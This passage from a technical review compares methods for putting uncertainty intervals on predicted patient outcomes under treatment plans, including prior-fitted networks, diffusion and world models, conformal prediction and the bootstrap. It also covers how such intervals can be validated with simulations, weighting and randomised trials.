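*Uncertainty Quantification for Conditional Treatment Effect Estimation under Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to the Bayesian g-formula. It adds parameter uncertainty to neural networks that simulate patients forward, as the *G-Net* paper had proposed. One version uses dropout, and another uses a *deep ensemble*, several copies of the network trained separately. On two simulated data sets and real records of patients with sepsis, including parameter uncertainty made the predicted distributions more reliable. It also improved treatment decisions, especially in avoiding the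 worst outcomes. This supports using dropout, since even a poor approximation to the posterior may be better than treating the parameters as known.

Forward simulation can handle time-varying confounding, which the model of Hess and colleagues does not adjust for, but their model approximates the posterior more flexibly than dropout does. The two methods could in principle be combined by drawing the weights for each simulated patient from a stochastic differential equation. Training would be harder because the network would have to predict every measurement that influences later treatment, as well as the final outcome.

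## Can useful intervals be had without fitting a posterior?

Fitting a posterior to a neural network is slow, and the approximations can be poor. Researchers can instead get an interval by training a network in advance on simulated diseases, training one to generate outcomes at random, measuring how wrong a model was for past patients, or refitting a model many times. These intervals may look alike, but they include different kinds of uncertainty.

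### Learning Bayes' rule from simulations

Developers train a *prior-fitted network* before they have any of a hospital's records. They write a program that generates made-up diseases and simulates patients with each one. The network learns to predict one patient's outcome from the records of others with the same disease. It can then make predictions from real records without further training.

Such a network can learn to output the posterior predictive distribution without calculating a posterior. Suppose the program generates drugs, half of which cure 30% of patients and half 70%. It simulates three patients on each drug and then a fourth. Out of a million drugs, about 315,000 cure exactly two of the first three patients, and about 183,000 of those, or 58%, also cure the fourth. After seeing two cures in three, the network therefore does best by outputting a 58% probability of cure for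 the fourth patient. Bayes' rule gives the same result. After two cures in three, there is a 70% probability that the drug is the better kind, and $0.7\times70\%+0.3\times30\%=58\%$.

In general, training minimises the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability (or density) that the network gave to the outcome that occurred. Over all the simulated data sets, this average is

$$E\big[-\log q(Y[a]\mid H,\mathcal D)\big]=E\big[-\log p(Y[a]\mid H,\mathcal D)\big]+E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

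Here $p$ is the posterior predictive distribution, and its prior is the distribution from which the program generates diseases. The network cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. Successful training therefore brings the network's output close to $p$, which includes both parameter and outcome uncertainty.

This is true only on average over the diseases that the program simulates. If a real disease behaves in a way that the program rarely simulates, the network may predict it badly. An analyst can change the prior of an ordinary Bayesian model and refit the model, but changing the prior of a prior-fitted network means repeating all of its training.

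### CausalLongPFN

Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, all from 2025, are prior-fitted networks for estimating treatment effects from data without repeated measurements. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* extends the approach to plans with several treatments. Its network, CausalLongPFN, was trained on 2.56 million invented diseases.

Each disease has four possible treatments and between one and ten measurements that influence one another over time. The program chooses most of these influences at random. It sometimes adds a pattern common in medicine, such as a drug effect that builds up or a measurement that returns to a baseline. In 12% of diseases, the rules change partway through. The simulated doctors usually consider the patient's condition when choosing a treatment, so the records contain time-varying confounding.

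For each disease, the network receives the records of 3 to 500 patients and the history of a new patient whose next outcome it must predict. One transformer summarises each history, and a second compares the new patient with labelled examples from the other patients. The output is a mixture of five normal distributions, so it can have more than one peak.

The paper compares CausalLongPFN with six methods that had to be trained separately for each task. The tasks came from simulators of lung cancer, HIV and the blood thinner warfarin, and from real intensive-care records. CausalLongPFN had the lowest average error one step ahead, at 0.222, but a marginal structural model, a much simpler method, was almost as good at 0.223. Five steps ahead, its error was 0.389, against 0.350 for the best of the other methods, the recurrent marginal structural network. The gap was large for lung cancer (0.385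 against 0.246). On the intensive-care records, CausalLongPFN narrowly had the lowest error (0.688 against 0.694 for the G-Transformer).

No method had more than 500 patients to learn from, which put the larger networks at a disadvantage. The Causal Transformer had a five-step error of 0.871, but researchers usually train it on about 10,000 simulated patients. The results therefore support using CausalLongPFN for small groups of patients, but are weaker evidence for using it on large registries.

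Its intervals for the next outcome were too narrow on three of the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 70% | 78% |
| HIV | 75% | 85% |
| Intensive care, treatments actually given | 73% | 84% |
| Warfarin | 86% | 93% |
| Average | 76% | 85% |

For lung cancer, the 90% intervals missed 22% of outcomes, more than twice the expected 10%. One likely cause is how the program calculates outcomes for training. In 70% of the training tasks, the treatment plan is hypothetical and the program replaces all future random noise with its average. From these tasks, the network learns a distribution that includes uncertainty about how the disease works but leaves out future random variation. The other 30% of tasks keep the noise, so the final intervals probably reflect only part of that variation. Retraining the network with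 the noise kept in every task would test this explanation.

### Feeding averages forward

The table covers only predictions one step ahead. For longer forecasts, CausalLongPFN predicts the next outcome, adds the average of that prediction to the patient's history as if it were a measurement, and then predicts the following outcome.

Feeding averages forward loses uncertainty at every step. Suppose a patient's blood pressure changes by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. Five days ahead, the standard deviation is $4\sqrt5\approx8.9$ mmHg. A model that feeds averages forward includes only the last day's variation, so it gives a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, and its 90% interval would contain the actual blood pressure only about 54% of the time.

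The paper suggests drawing a random outcome at each step instead and adding that to the history. This would give the correct distribution if the one-step predictions were correct, because

$$p(y_1,y_2\mid H,\mathcal D)=p(y_1\mid H,\mathcal D)\;p(y_2\mid y_1,H,\mathcal D).$$

A prior-fitted network adds each outcome it draws to the evidence for its next prediction, so it has no equivalent of dropout's mask to hold fixed between steps.

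### Generating outcomes from noise

*Causal Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Outcome Distributions in Longitudinal Data* uses the technique behind many image generators. In training, a computer takes a sequence of outcomes $z_0$ and gradually buries it in noise:

$$z_k=\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,z_{k-1}+\sqrt{\beta_k}\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is standard normal noise. With $\beta_k=0.1$, a step keeps 95% of the previous value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A network learns to estimate the noise. To make a prediction, the computer starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, using the patient's history and treatment plan as a guide. Each run produces one possible outcome, and many runs produce a distribution, which can have any shape.

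The paper tested this Causal Diffusion Model on the tumour-growth simulator at 16 levels of confounding. The task was to predict the next tumour volume under no treatment, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both. The score was the *Wasserstein distance*, the average gap between matching quantiles of the predicted and true distributions. If the predicted volumes are 10, 12 and 17 and the true ones are 11, 12 and 15, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is their average, 1.

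The diffusion model had the smallest distance at all 16 levels of confounding. The abstract gives the improvement as 15–30%, but at five levels the model was only 7–13% better than the next-best method. Its median predictions were less accurate than the best rival's when confounding was weak. At level 3, for example, its typical error was 1.61% of the maximum tumour volume, compared with 0.93% for the best rival.

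The comparison of distributions was also unfair to the competing methods. The spread in their predictions came from dropout, which approximates parameter uncertainty, while the true distribution consisted of repeated simulations of the same patient, which differ only through random noise. *G-Net* describes a way to simulate this variation, but this test used dropout for G-Net too.

The test may barely measure the width of the predicted distributions. In the version of the simulator used to test CausalLongPFN, the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1% of the tumour's volume. If the noise was that small here, the distance depended mainly on where a prediction was centred.

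Like the model of Hess and colleagues, the diffusion model does not adjust for confounding. If the patient's history is complete, this does not bias its predictions of the next outcome, but time-varying confounding would bias its predictions several steps ahead.

All its draws come from a single fitted network, so they leave out parameter uncertainty. This may matter little with the experiment's 10,000 training patients, but it would matter more with 300. Drawing more outcomes would not reveal the problem.

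### A world model for surgery

A *world model* is a network that simulates how a situation changes in response to actions. *Beyond static risk scores* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for patients awaiting surgery. The model condenses a patient's record into a hidden state and simulates how that state changes under a planned series of interventions, such as changing the medication or the timing of the operation. It converts the simulated course into risks of complications. Each step includes a random component, so repeated simulations differ.

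The model ranked 6,000 surgical patients from a US hospital database by their risk of complications better than the G-Transformer did (0.883 against 0.861, where 1 is perfect). Among patients who did well, its suggested interventions agreed with the doctors' decisions 76% of the time. Li and colleagues say this agreement does not measure whether following the suggestions would help patients.

The model runs 50 simulations for each plan. Li and colleagues say its random component captures both the individual patient's variability and epistemic uncertainty. The claim about epistemic uncertainty is doubtful, because all 50 simulations use the same fitted parameters.

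Suppose half the simulated courses lead to a 10% risk of complications and the other half to a 30% risk. The average is 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This spread describes what may happen to the patient before the operation, so it could be the same even with a million training patients. A doctor might misread it as a sign that the risk is poorly known and that more data could reduce the uncertainty. A model trained on only 200 patients could give 20% in every simulation, for a standard deviation of zero, and still be badly wrong.

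Li and colleagues have a separate safeguard that rejects simulated courses too unlike those of the training patients. About 95% of courses passed. The safeguard makes sense because parameter uncertainty tends to be largest for unusual patients, but it does not widen the interval for a patient just inside the limit.

### Learning from past errors

*Conformal prediction* can put intervals around the predictions of any model, Bayesian or not. It requires *calibration* patients, whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data.

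Suppose a model predicts blood pressure three months after patients start a drug. For nine calibration patients, its predictions were off by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 14 mmHg. If a tenth patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. So there is an 80% chance that it will be at most 10 mmHg, the eighth smallest of the nine known errors. If the model predicts 135 mmHg for the tenth patient, the 80% prediction interval is 125 to 145 mmHg.

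With $n$ calibration patients and a stated probability of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration patients, because with fewer, $k$ is greater than $n$.

The model does not have to be correct. A bad model makes large errors and so gets wide intervals. Those errors come from both parameter and outcome uncertainty, which the method does not separate, so it cannot show whether more training data would narrow the interval.

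In this simple version, every patient's interval has the same width. A common refinement starts from the model's own interval, which may be wider for some patients than for others, and moves both ends by the same amount $\eta$. Each calibration patient gets the score

$$V=\max(\text{lower end}-Y,\;Y-\text{upper end}),$$

which is positive if the outcome $Y$ fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. The ranking rule is then applied to these scores to find $\eta$. If a Bayesian model gives an interval of 115 to 155 mmHg and $\eta$ is 4, the corrected interval is 111 to 159.

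### Weighting for potential outcomes

The nine patients in the example must all have taken the drug, because nobody else's outcome shows what happens under it. But the patients who took it may differ from those now considering it. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) corrects for this by weighting each calibration patient by $1/e$, where $e$ is the probability that a patient of that kind receives the drug.

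Suppose the two patients with the largest errors are frail and the other seven are fit. Doctors give the drug to 80% of fit patients and 20% of frail ones, so each fit patient gets a weight of 1.25 and each frail patient a weight of 5. The new patient also gets a weight, which is assigned to an error that could be any size.

| Error | Weight | Share of total, new patient fit | Share of total, new patient frail |
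|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 mmHg (seven patients) | 1.25 each | 44% | 37% |
| 10 mmHg | 5 | 25% | 21% |
| 14 mmHg | 5 | 25% | 21% |
| Unknown (the new patient) | 1.25 or 5 | 6% | 21% |

An 80% interval has to include errors with at least 80% of the total weight. For a fit patient, errors up to 10 mmHg have 69% of the weight and errors up to 14 mmHg have 94%, so the half-width rises from 10 to 14 mmHg. For a frail patient, all nine known errors have only 79% of the weight, so the interval is infinite. An infinite interval doesn't help in choosing a treatment, but it shows that the records contain too few frail patients on the drug. BART, by contrast, can give intervals that are too narrow for patients unlike those in the records.

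In a randomised trial with known treatment probabilities, coverage is at least the stated probability on average over patients, however bad the model or small the trial. Lei and Candès show that with ordinary records and no unmeasured confounding, coverage is approximately right in large samples if either the treatment probabilities or the quantiles of the outcome are estimated well. If the weights are scaled to average 1 and have an average absolute error of 0.06, the coverage of a 95% interval could fall by half that error, or 3 percentage points, to 92%.

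Lei and Candès compared methods on simulated data sets of 1,000 patients. BART's prediction intervals had good coverage when outcomes varied equally for all patients, but too little coverage when the variability differed between patients. The conformal intervals had close to 95% coverage in all eight settings. When they applied the conformal correction to BART, the intervals were almost as narrow as BART's own in the settings where BART already did well. Conformal prediction can therefore correct the width of intervals whose shape comes from a Bayesian model.

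Conformal prediction can also give an interval for the difference between two treatments without assuming how their potential outcomes are related. Suppose the 97.5% interval for a patient's blood pressure is 120 to 140 on one drug and 130 to 150 on another. The difference, first minus second, is then between −30 and 10 with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the correlation, but this interval is very wide.

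There may be too few treated patients for calibration. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) uses a generative model to add synthetic outcomes for untreated patients, while preserving the guarantee of average coverage.

### Several treatment decisions

Weighting becomes much harder with a sequence of treatments. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) calibrates on patients whose treatments match the plan at every decision, and weights them by the inverse probability of a complete match. If each of ten decisions is an even choice between two treatments, only about ten patients in 10,000 match a given plan, too few for a 95% interval. Errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply. If the estimated probability at each decision is 10% too low, the weight after ten decisions is 2.9 times too large.

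Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, avoid this by considering one decision at a time. They predict how treating a person now would change that person's next outcome. Their method is for trials that repeatedly randomise each person's treatment, so the treatment probabilities are known.

Repeated measurements create another difficulty. A new measurement is not equally likely to have any rank among the old ones if people or treatments change over time. Bose and Dempsey prove a weaker guarantee:

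$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the weight given to past measurement $k$. The distance $d_k$ is 0 if swapping that measurement with the new one would leave the distribution of scores unchanged, and 1 if it would change the distribution completely. Recent measurements usually have smaller distances, so Bose and Dempsey give them more weight. In one simulation, a helpful treatment became harmful near the end of the study. Intervals that favoured recent data kept their coverage, while those with equal weights fell short.

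They also applied the method to 1,563 medical interns, who received phone notifications in randomly chosen weeks. The intervals for a notification's effect on an intern's mood, rated from 1 to 10, were almost 6 points wide on average. An interval that wide can hardly show whether notifications help a particular intern.

Some of this width is unnecessary. In simulations where the true effects were known, 95% intervals contained 96% to 100% of them. Nobody can observe an individual effect, so the method calibrates on a noisy substitute. An intern had a 25% chance of receiving no notification in a given week, so for those weeks the substitute multiplies the difference between actual and predicted mood by four.

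Other recent versions use a patient's history without comparing treatment plans. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) predicts survival from measurements up to the moment of decision. In its simulations, using later measurements to correct for patients who leave a study gives better coverage than using only the first measurements. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) updates its intervals as new results arrive.

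*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) predicts how many days patients will spend in hospital, and uses data from people whose follow-up ended early. For example, if someone had already spent 11 days in hospital when follow-up ended, we know their total stay falls outside an interval that stops at 10 days.

*Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) predicts potential outcomes over time, but when it uses other measurements, it assumes that treatment does not affect them. This assumption rules out the feedback between CD4 count and treatment in HIV care.

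### Refitting the model

The bootstrap comes closest to imitating a posterior. It draws patients at random from the records, with replacement, to make a data set of the original size, then refits the model and repeats the process many times. It has to resample whole patients because visits by the same person are not independent. In the Bayesian g-formula, each refit can take the place of a draw from the posterior. Simulating the patient's future under the treatment plan from each refitted model then gives results that include both parameter and outcome uncertainty.

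The bootstrap has no prior to help when data are sparse. In the earlier example, all four patients survived, so every resample of them also contains no deaths. A model that estimates the risk of death from these patients alone gives 0% every time, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

The refits can also share a mistake. If a method smooths away part of a treatment's effect, it will do so in every resample, and the refits will be similar but wrong. This may explain why bootstrap intervals from the X-learner, a method for estimating treatment effects, performed poorly in Lei and Candès's simulations. The intervals contained the average effect for patients with given characteristics too rarely in all eight settings. Coverage was worse with 100 characteristics than with ten.

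A deep ensemble usually trains every copy of a network on the same patients, from different random starting points. Its spread shows how much the predictions depend on the starting point, which is only part of parameter uncertainty. Ordinary linear regression, for example, has one best solution, so every copy would give identical predictions even with data from only 20 patients. Bootstrap refits would give different predictions because each is fitted to a different resample of the patients.

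Many different sets of weights can fit a neural network's training data well, and separately trained copies of a network often disagree more where data are sparse. This may be why ensembles of such copies helped in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. But with only five copies, the estimated standard deviation of the predictions is itself uncertain by about 35%. A more precise estimate would need a larger ensemble, and training 20 copies of a network like TE-CDE, at 22 hours each, would take 440 hours of computing.

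Researchers sometimes already have several trained copies of a model. Li and colleagues, for example, trained their surgical world model from ten random starting points to see how much its accuracy varied. Running five simulations from each of the ten versions would take about as long as running 50 from one, and would show some of the uncertainty that their simulations leave out.

For a single treatment decision in a randomised trial, conformal prediction gives the strongest guarantee of the methods here. For plans with several decisions, a bootstrapped g-formula seems the best substitute for a posterior when records are plentiful, but a prior is hard to replace when they are few. A prior-fitted network has a prior, but the only such network tested on these plans gives intervals that are too narrow. Outside randomised trials, all these methods must assume no unmeasured confounding.

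| Method | Parameter uncertainty | Outcome uncertainty | Plans with several decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted posterior | Yes, as far as the approximation is good | Yes | Can simulate patients forward with the g-formula |
| Prior-fitted network | Yes, under the simulator's prior | Only if the training outcomes include noise | CausalLongPFN feeds averages forward, which loses uncertainty |
| Diffusion or world model | Not from a single fit | Yes | Can simulate whole plans, but may not adjust for time-varying confounding |
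| Conformal prediction | Included in the total width | Included in the total width | Few patients match the whole plan |
| Bootstrap | Approximately, but poor with sparse data | If each refit also simulates outcomes | Can replace posterior draws in the g-formula |
| Deep ensemble | Partly | If each copy also simulates outcomes | Can replace posterior draws in the g-formula |

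## How can intervals be checked for outcomes that never happened?

If a patient follows the plan that a prediction assumed, we can check whether the outcome falls inside the interval. We never observe the patient's outcome under any other plan, so we have nothing to compare with those intervals. The measures of a good interval are the same in both cases, so the difficulty is finding outcomes to apply them to.

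### Coverage, width and two other measures

Coverage is the first thing to check, and a few hundred patients are enough for a rough estimate. If a model's 90% intervals are correct, then in a sample of 200 patients they will usually contain between 86% and 94% of the outcomes.

Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, because a model can have perfect coverage with intervals that are needlessly wide. Suppose blood pressure on a drug has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg across all patients, but only 8 mmHg among patients with the same history. A model that ignores history could give everybody the same 90% interval, 49 mmHg wide, while one that uses history well would give intervals 26 mmHg wide. Both would have 90% coverage, but the narrower intervals would be much more useful.

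The *probability integral transform* tests the whole predicted distribution, whereas coverage tests only one interval. The transform is the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If a model predicts a blood pressure of 135 with a standard deviation of 10, and the patient's blood pressure is 145, the value is $\Phi(1)=0.84$. When the predicted distributions are correct, 10% of patients have values in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. If the true standard deviation were 15 instead of 10, about 20% would have values in the lowest tenth and another 20% in the highest.

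The transform can also reveal lopsided errors. If 10% of outcomes fall below a 90% interval and none fall above it, the interval's coverage is correct, but a doctor who relied on it would underestimate the risk of a dangerously low neutrophil count.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) combines accuracy and width in one number, in the units of the outcome. If $y$ is the outcome, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predicted distribution, then

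$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

Lower is better. On average over many patients, no prediction scores better than the true distribution. Here are the scores of three predictions for a patient whose blood pressure turns out to be 138:

| Prediction | Average distance from outcome | Half the average distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 or 140, equally likely | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
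| 135 for certain | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 120 or 150, equally likely | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The CRPS is not very sensitive to intervals that are too narrow, so coverage needs to be checked even when the CRPS is good. If a model predicts a standard deviation of 10 when the true value is 15, its average score is 8.7, only 3% worse than the best possible 8.5, but its 90% intervals contain only 73% of outcomes.

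With a yes-or-no outcome, the CRPS becomes the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. The counterpart of coverage is *calibration*. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of about 20% should have the outcome.

### How 90% coverage can hide a failure

Suppose 1,000 patients took a drug, 900 of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind. A model's 90% intervals contain 95% of the common patients' outcomes and 45% of the rare patients'. Overall coverage is

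$$\frac{900\times95\%+100\times45\%}{1000}=90\%.$$

Overall coverage matches its target exactly, although the intervals miss more than half of the outcomes in the rare group. Even the conformal guarantee allows this, because it holds only on average over patients.

The remedy is to calculate coverage separately for different groups, such as age groups, ethnic groups and patients who received each treatment. Patients who received a treatment unusual for people like them deserve particular attention, because the model had the least data on how such patients respond to it. But coverage estimates for small groups are noisy. In a group of ten, correct 90% intervals will miss at least three outcomes about 7% of the time, so we should expect one or two of every 20 such groups to have that many misses by chance.

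### Simulated patients

A simulator can run the same patient under every treatment plan, so it supplies the outcomes that real records lack. Hess and colleagues' tumour results came from simulated patients, as did most of the coverage figures in *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*.

But whoever writes the simulator decides what influences the doctors, and usually puts all of it in the record. They also choose the noise distribution, often a normal one, which many of the models assume too. A model can therefore have excellent coverage in the simulation because it shares the simulator's assumptions, and lose that coverage with real patients.

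A simulation is more realistic when it starts from real patient histories, though the patients' responses to treatment are still invented. Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments*, used the first 24 hours of 6,000 intensive-care records as the history before the first treatment decision. They simulated everything afterwards: treatments, later measurements, deaths and losses to follow-up. Their method estimated the effects of treatment on survival with 23–37% less error than the best alternative.

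### Why predicting what happened is not enough

Real records contain no invented responses, but they can test predictions only for the treatments that patients received. A model can predict well for those treatments and still be wrong about others, as Lyu, Li and colleagues found with their own model in *TWICE* (2026). They trained a transformer on the records of 127,332 intensive-care patients. It simulated 50 possible futures for each test patient, and they used these to calculate the risks of 19 outcomes, such as low blood pressure or death. The model ranked patients by risk about as well as the best of 144 models trained for these specific outcomes (0.836 against 0.834, where 1 is perfect).

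The simulated futures also varied by about the right amount. If they come from the correct distribution, a patient's real next day should resemble a simulated day as much as two simulated days resemble each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in recorded events was 0.526 between real and simulated days and 0.522 between two simulated ones.

Lyu and colleagues then added treatments to the patient records and simulated what would follow. For patients with high potassium, adding insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the predicted chance that the next reading would be below 5.5 mmol/L by 1.8 percentage points. Adding potassium chloride, which raises potassium, also increased that chance, by 1.3 points. For patients with low blood pressure, adding norepinephrine, a drug that raises it, slightly reduced the predicted chance that the next reading would be adequate.

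The model had learned some drug effects. It correctly predicted that insulin can cause low blood sugar, and its predictions barely changed for a stomach drug that should not affect these measurements. Its errors were in predicting the measurement that each treatment was meant to correct. The likely reason is that doctors act on information outside the record. For example, a doctor may know that a high potassium reading came from a damaged blood sample. The model then learns to use a treatment order as a sign of the patient's condition.

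Tests on the treatments patients actually received may miss this fault. If doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is not recovering, a forecast of low blood pressure after norepinephrine is correct for those patients, but wrong as a prediction of what the drug would do for a patient who might or might not receive it.

Even when the record is complete, the mix of patients who received a treatment may differ from the mix of those considering it. Suppose the 900 common and 100 rare patients came from a population with 1,000 of each kind, and doctors gave the drug to 90% of the common patients and 10% of the rare ones. Coverage among those who took the drug is 90%, but it would have been 70% if everybody had taken it.

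### Weighting the patients who followed the plan

Weights can correct for the different mix, as they did in conformal prediction. Each common patient gets a weight of $1/0.9\approx1.11$ and each rare patient a weight of $1/0.1=10$. Each group then counts as 1,000 patients, and the weighted coverage is 70%. The cost is a loss of precision, because the answer now depends heavily on 100 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size gives

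$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{2000^2}{900\times1.11^2+100\times10^2}\approx360,$$

so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend this to plans that last for several visits. They follow each patient for as long as the patient's treatment matches the plan and discard what happens after the first departure from it. A patient who is still on the plan at time $t$ gets the weight

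$$w(t)=\prod_{s\le t}\frac{1}{P(A_s=a_s\mid\text{on the plan so far},\,H_s)},$$

where $H_s$ is the history up to visit $s$. Suppose the plan is to give no treatment, and a patient's chances of remaining untreated at three visits were 90%, 80% and 50%. The chance of remaining untreated throughout was 36%, so this patient gets a weight of 2.8 and also represents similar patients who started treatment.

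The method requires consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding at every visit. It also requires a correct model of how doctors chose treatments. Researchers have to fit that model to the validation records, because the doctors in those records may have chosen treatments differently from the doctors in the training records. The validation records must also contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, even if the prediction model does not use it.

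Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 3,000 patients and five visits. A measurement that changed over time affected both treatment and outcome, and treatment affected the measurement in turn. To find out what would happen under the treatment plan, they also simulated the same patients as if everyone had followed it. The table shows the ratio of observed to predicted risk when the plan was never to treat. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a lower ratio means the predicted risks are too high.

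| Prediction model | True ratio | Using only patients who were never treated | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| Predicts risks that are too high | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |

Checking the models on only the untreated patients made the correct model look wrong and the wrong model look nearly correct. This selection depends on later events. A patient who dies early can no longer start treatment, so the untreated group contains too many early deaths. For the plan of always treating, patients were selected at the first visit, and the same simple check had little bias.

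The original data sets contained an average of 1,980 events, such as deaths, but departures from each plan left only 1,122 for never treating and 534 for always treating. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke one of the method's assumptions, the weighted results became biased, but in 58 of 64 cases they were less biased than the simple comparison.

They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. Average predicted risks of death, or of becoming too ill for a transplant, were close to the weighted observations, with ratios of 0.98 without a transplant and 1.06 with one. But for the risk after a transplant, the model ranked patients only slightly better than chance (0.561, where chance is 0.5). Its predictions were about right on average but, like an interval that is the same for everyone, did little to identify which patients would do well.

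These tests concern predicted risks, but the same weights would work for interval coverage, the probability integral transform and the CRPS. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) describes two other ways to estimate a model's error under a plan. One predicts the error from patients' characteristics, and the other, a *doubly robust* method, combines that prediction with weights. The doubly robust estimate can be accurate even if either the prediction or the weights are wrong, but it still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

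Garriga and colleagues used the weighting method for intensive-care patients on drugs that raise blood pressure, and checked predictions of survival if the drugs continued for another six hours. Their method's Brier score was no better than the best alternative's for survival to 24 hours and 5.7% better for survival to 48 hours. These gains are much smaller than in their simulations, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because the Brier score includes chance variation in who dies, which no model can predict. The score also measured the accuracy of predicted survival under one plan rather than the predicted difference between two.

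Such tests are still unusual. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies on predicting outcomes under interventions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

### What the New Zealand records could not settle

Weighting cannot help if the records lack the reasons for treatment. The New Zealand heart-risk study by Lin and colleagues, known as PREDICT-CVD, shows how serious this can be. They estimated the five-year risk of people with untreated high blood pressure if they started drugs to lower it:

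| Source of the drugs' effect | Risk relative to no drugs | Median risk on the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the inputs of the prediction model | 1.12 | 3.9% |
| Weighted analysis of the same records | 1.16 | 4.5% |
| Published trials | 0.73 | 2.9% |

The median risk without the drugs was 3.9%. Both estimates from the records therefore suggest that the drugs do not help, or even do harm. Lin and colleagues consider this implausible and almost certainly a result of remaining confounding. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate runs from 0.69 to 1.62, so it does not rule out a benefit.

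A weighted validation on these records, using the same variables, could have made the wrong prediction look accurate, because the missing information would also have distorted the weights. Lin and colleagues call validating such models an outstanding challenge, since the models rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. They recommend using several methods and reporting the range of results. But agreement between two methods is weak evidence if both use the same records. Here the two estimates from the records roughly agreed, and only the trials showed that something was wrong.

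### What trials can check

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the outcomes in each arm are a fair sample of the potential outcomes under that treatment. Researchers could give a model each participant's history, predict the outcome under the assigned treatment, and calculate coverage, the probability integral transform and the CRPS for each arm and subgroup. If some participants stop taking the drug, these checks test predictions of the outcome under assignment to the drug rather than under actually taking it.

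A trial of this kind still cannot check an interval for one patient's treatment *effect*. In the earlier example of two plans, a model would fit the trial's results equally well whether it gave each patient a 10% or a 40% chance of needing plan $a$ to survive.

Comparing only a model's average prediction with a trial's average result is an even weaker test. Suppose the reductions in blood pressure from a drug average 10 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg among patients. A model that predicts a reduction of 10 mmHg for everyone, with a 95% prediction interval of 5 to 15 mmHg, matches the trial's average, but its intervals contain only about a third of patients' outcomes.

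The largest comparison of predictions with trial results so far used averages. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, trained a transformer called HealthFormer on repeated measurements of more than 15,000 people. They then used the summary tables of published trials to simulate the participants, and compared 41 predicted average effects with the published ones. All 41 predictions had the right direction, and 30 fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.

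The agreement in direction is less impressive than it sounds, because all the effects described are improvements, and a model that associated every treatment with improvement would also get the directions right. Falling inside the trial's interval is also an uneven test, because imprecise trials have wide intervals. The prediction for losartan, a 15.0% fall in blood pressure against a published 17.4%, counted as a miss. The prediction for losartan with empagliflozin counted as a success, although it was further off (15.0% against 10.8%).

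HealthFormer's intervals for these averages were sometimes far too narrow. Its 95% interval for the effect of rosuvastatin on LDL cholesterol was a reduction of 23% to 26%, while the trial's was 43% to 49%. Lutsker and colleagues suggest that such large changes were rare in the training data and that the model could not distinguish high statin doses from moderate ones.

Lyu and colleagues compared their intensive-care model with two trials. In ROSE, early use of a muscle-relaxing drug had no clear effect on deaths from severe lung injury, and the model also predicted almost none. But the model predicted almost no effect on deaths for any drug they tried, so it may have agreed with ROSE only because it was insensitive to drug effects. In RECOVERY, the steroid dexamethasone cut the death rate of ventilated Covid-19 patients to 0.64 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.81.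 The model estimated 0.95, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.04. The comparison was imperfect, partly because the model lacked the patients' Covid-19 test results.

Errors of this kind can become harder to notice when researchers use simulated patients to enlarge a real trial. *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effect from original RCTs* (2025) tested this by adding AI-generated patients to the control groups of two trials. The estimated effect could be twice the real one or have the wrong sign, and the added patients also made the estimate look more precise.

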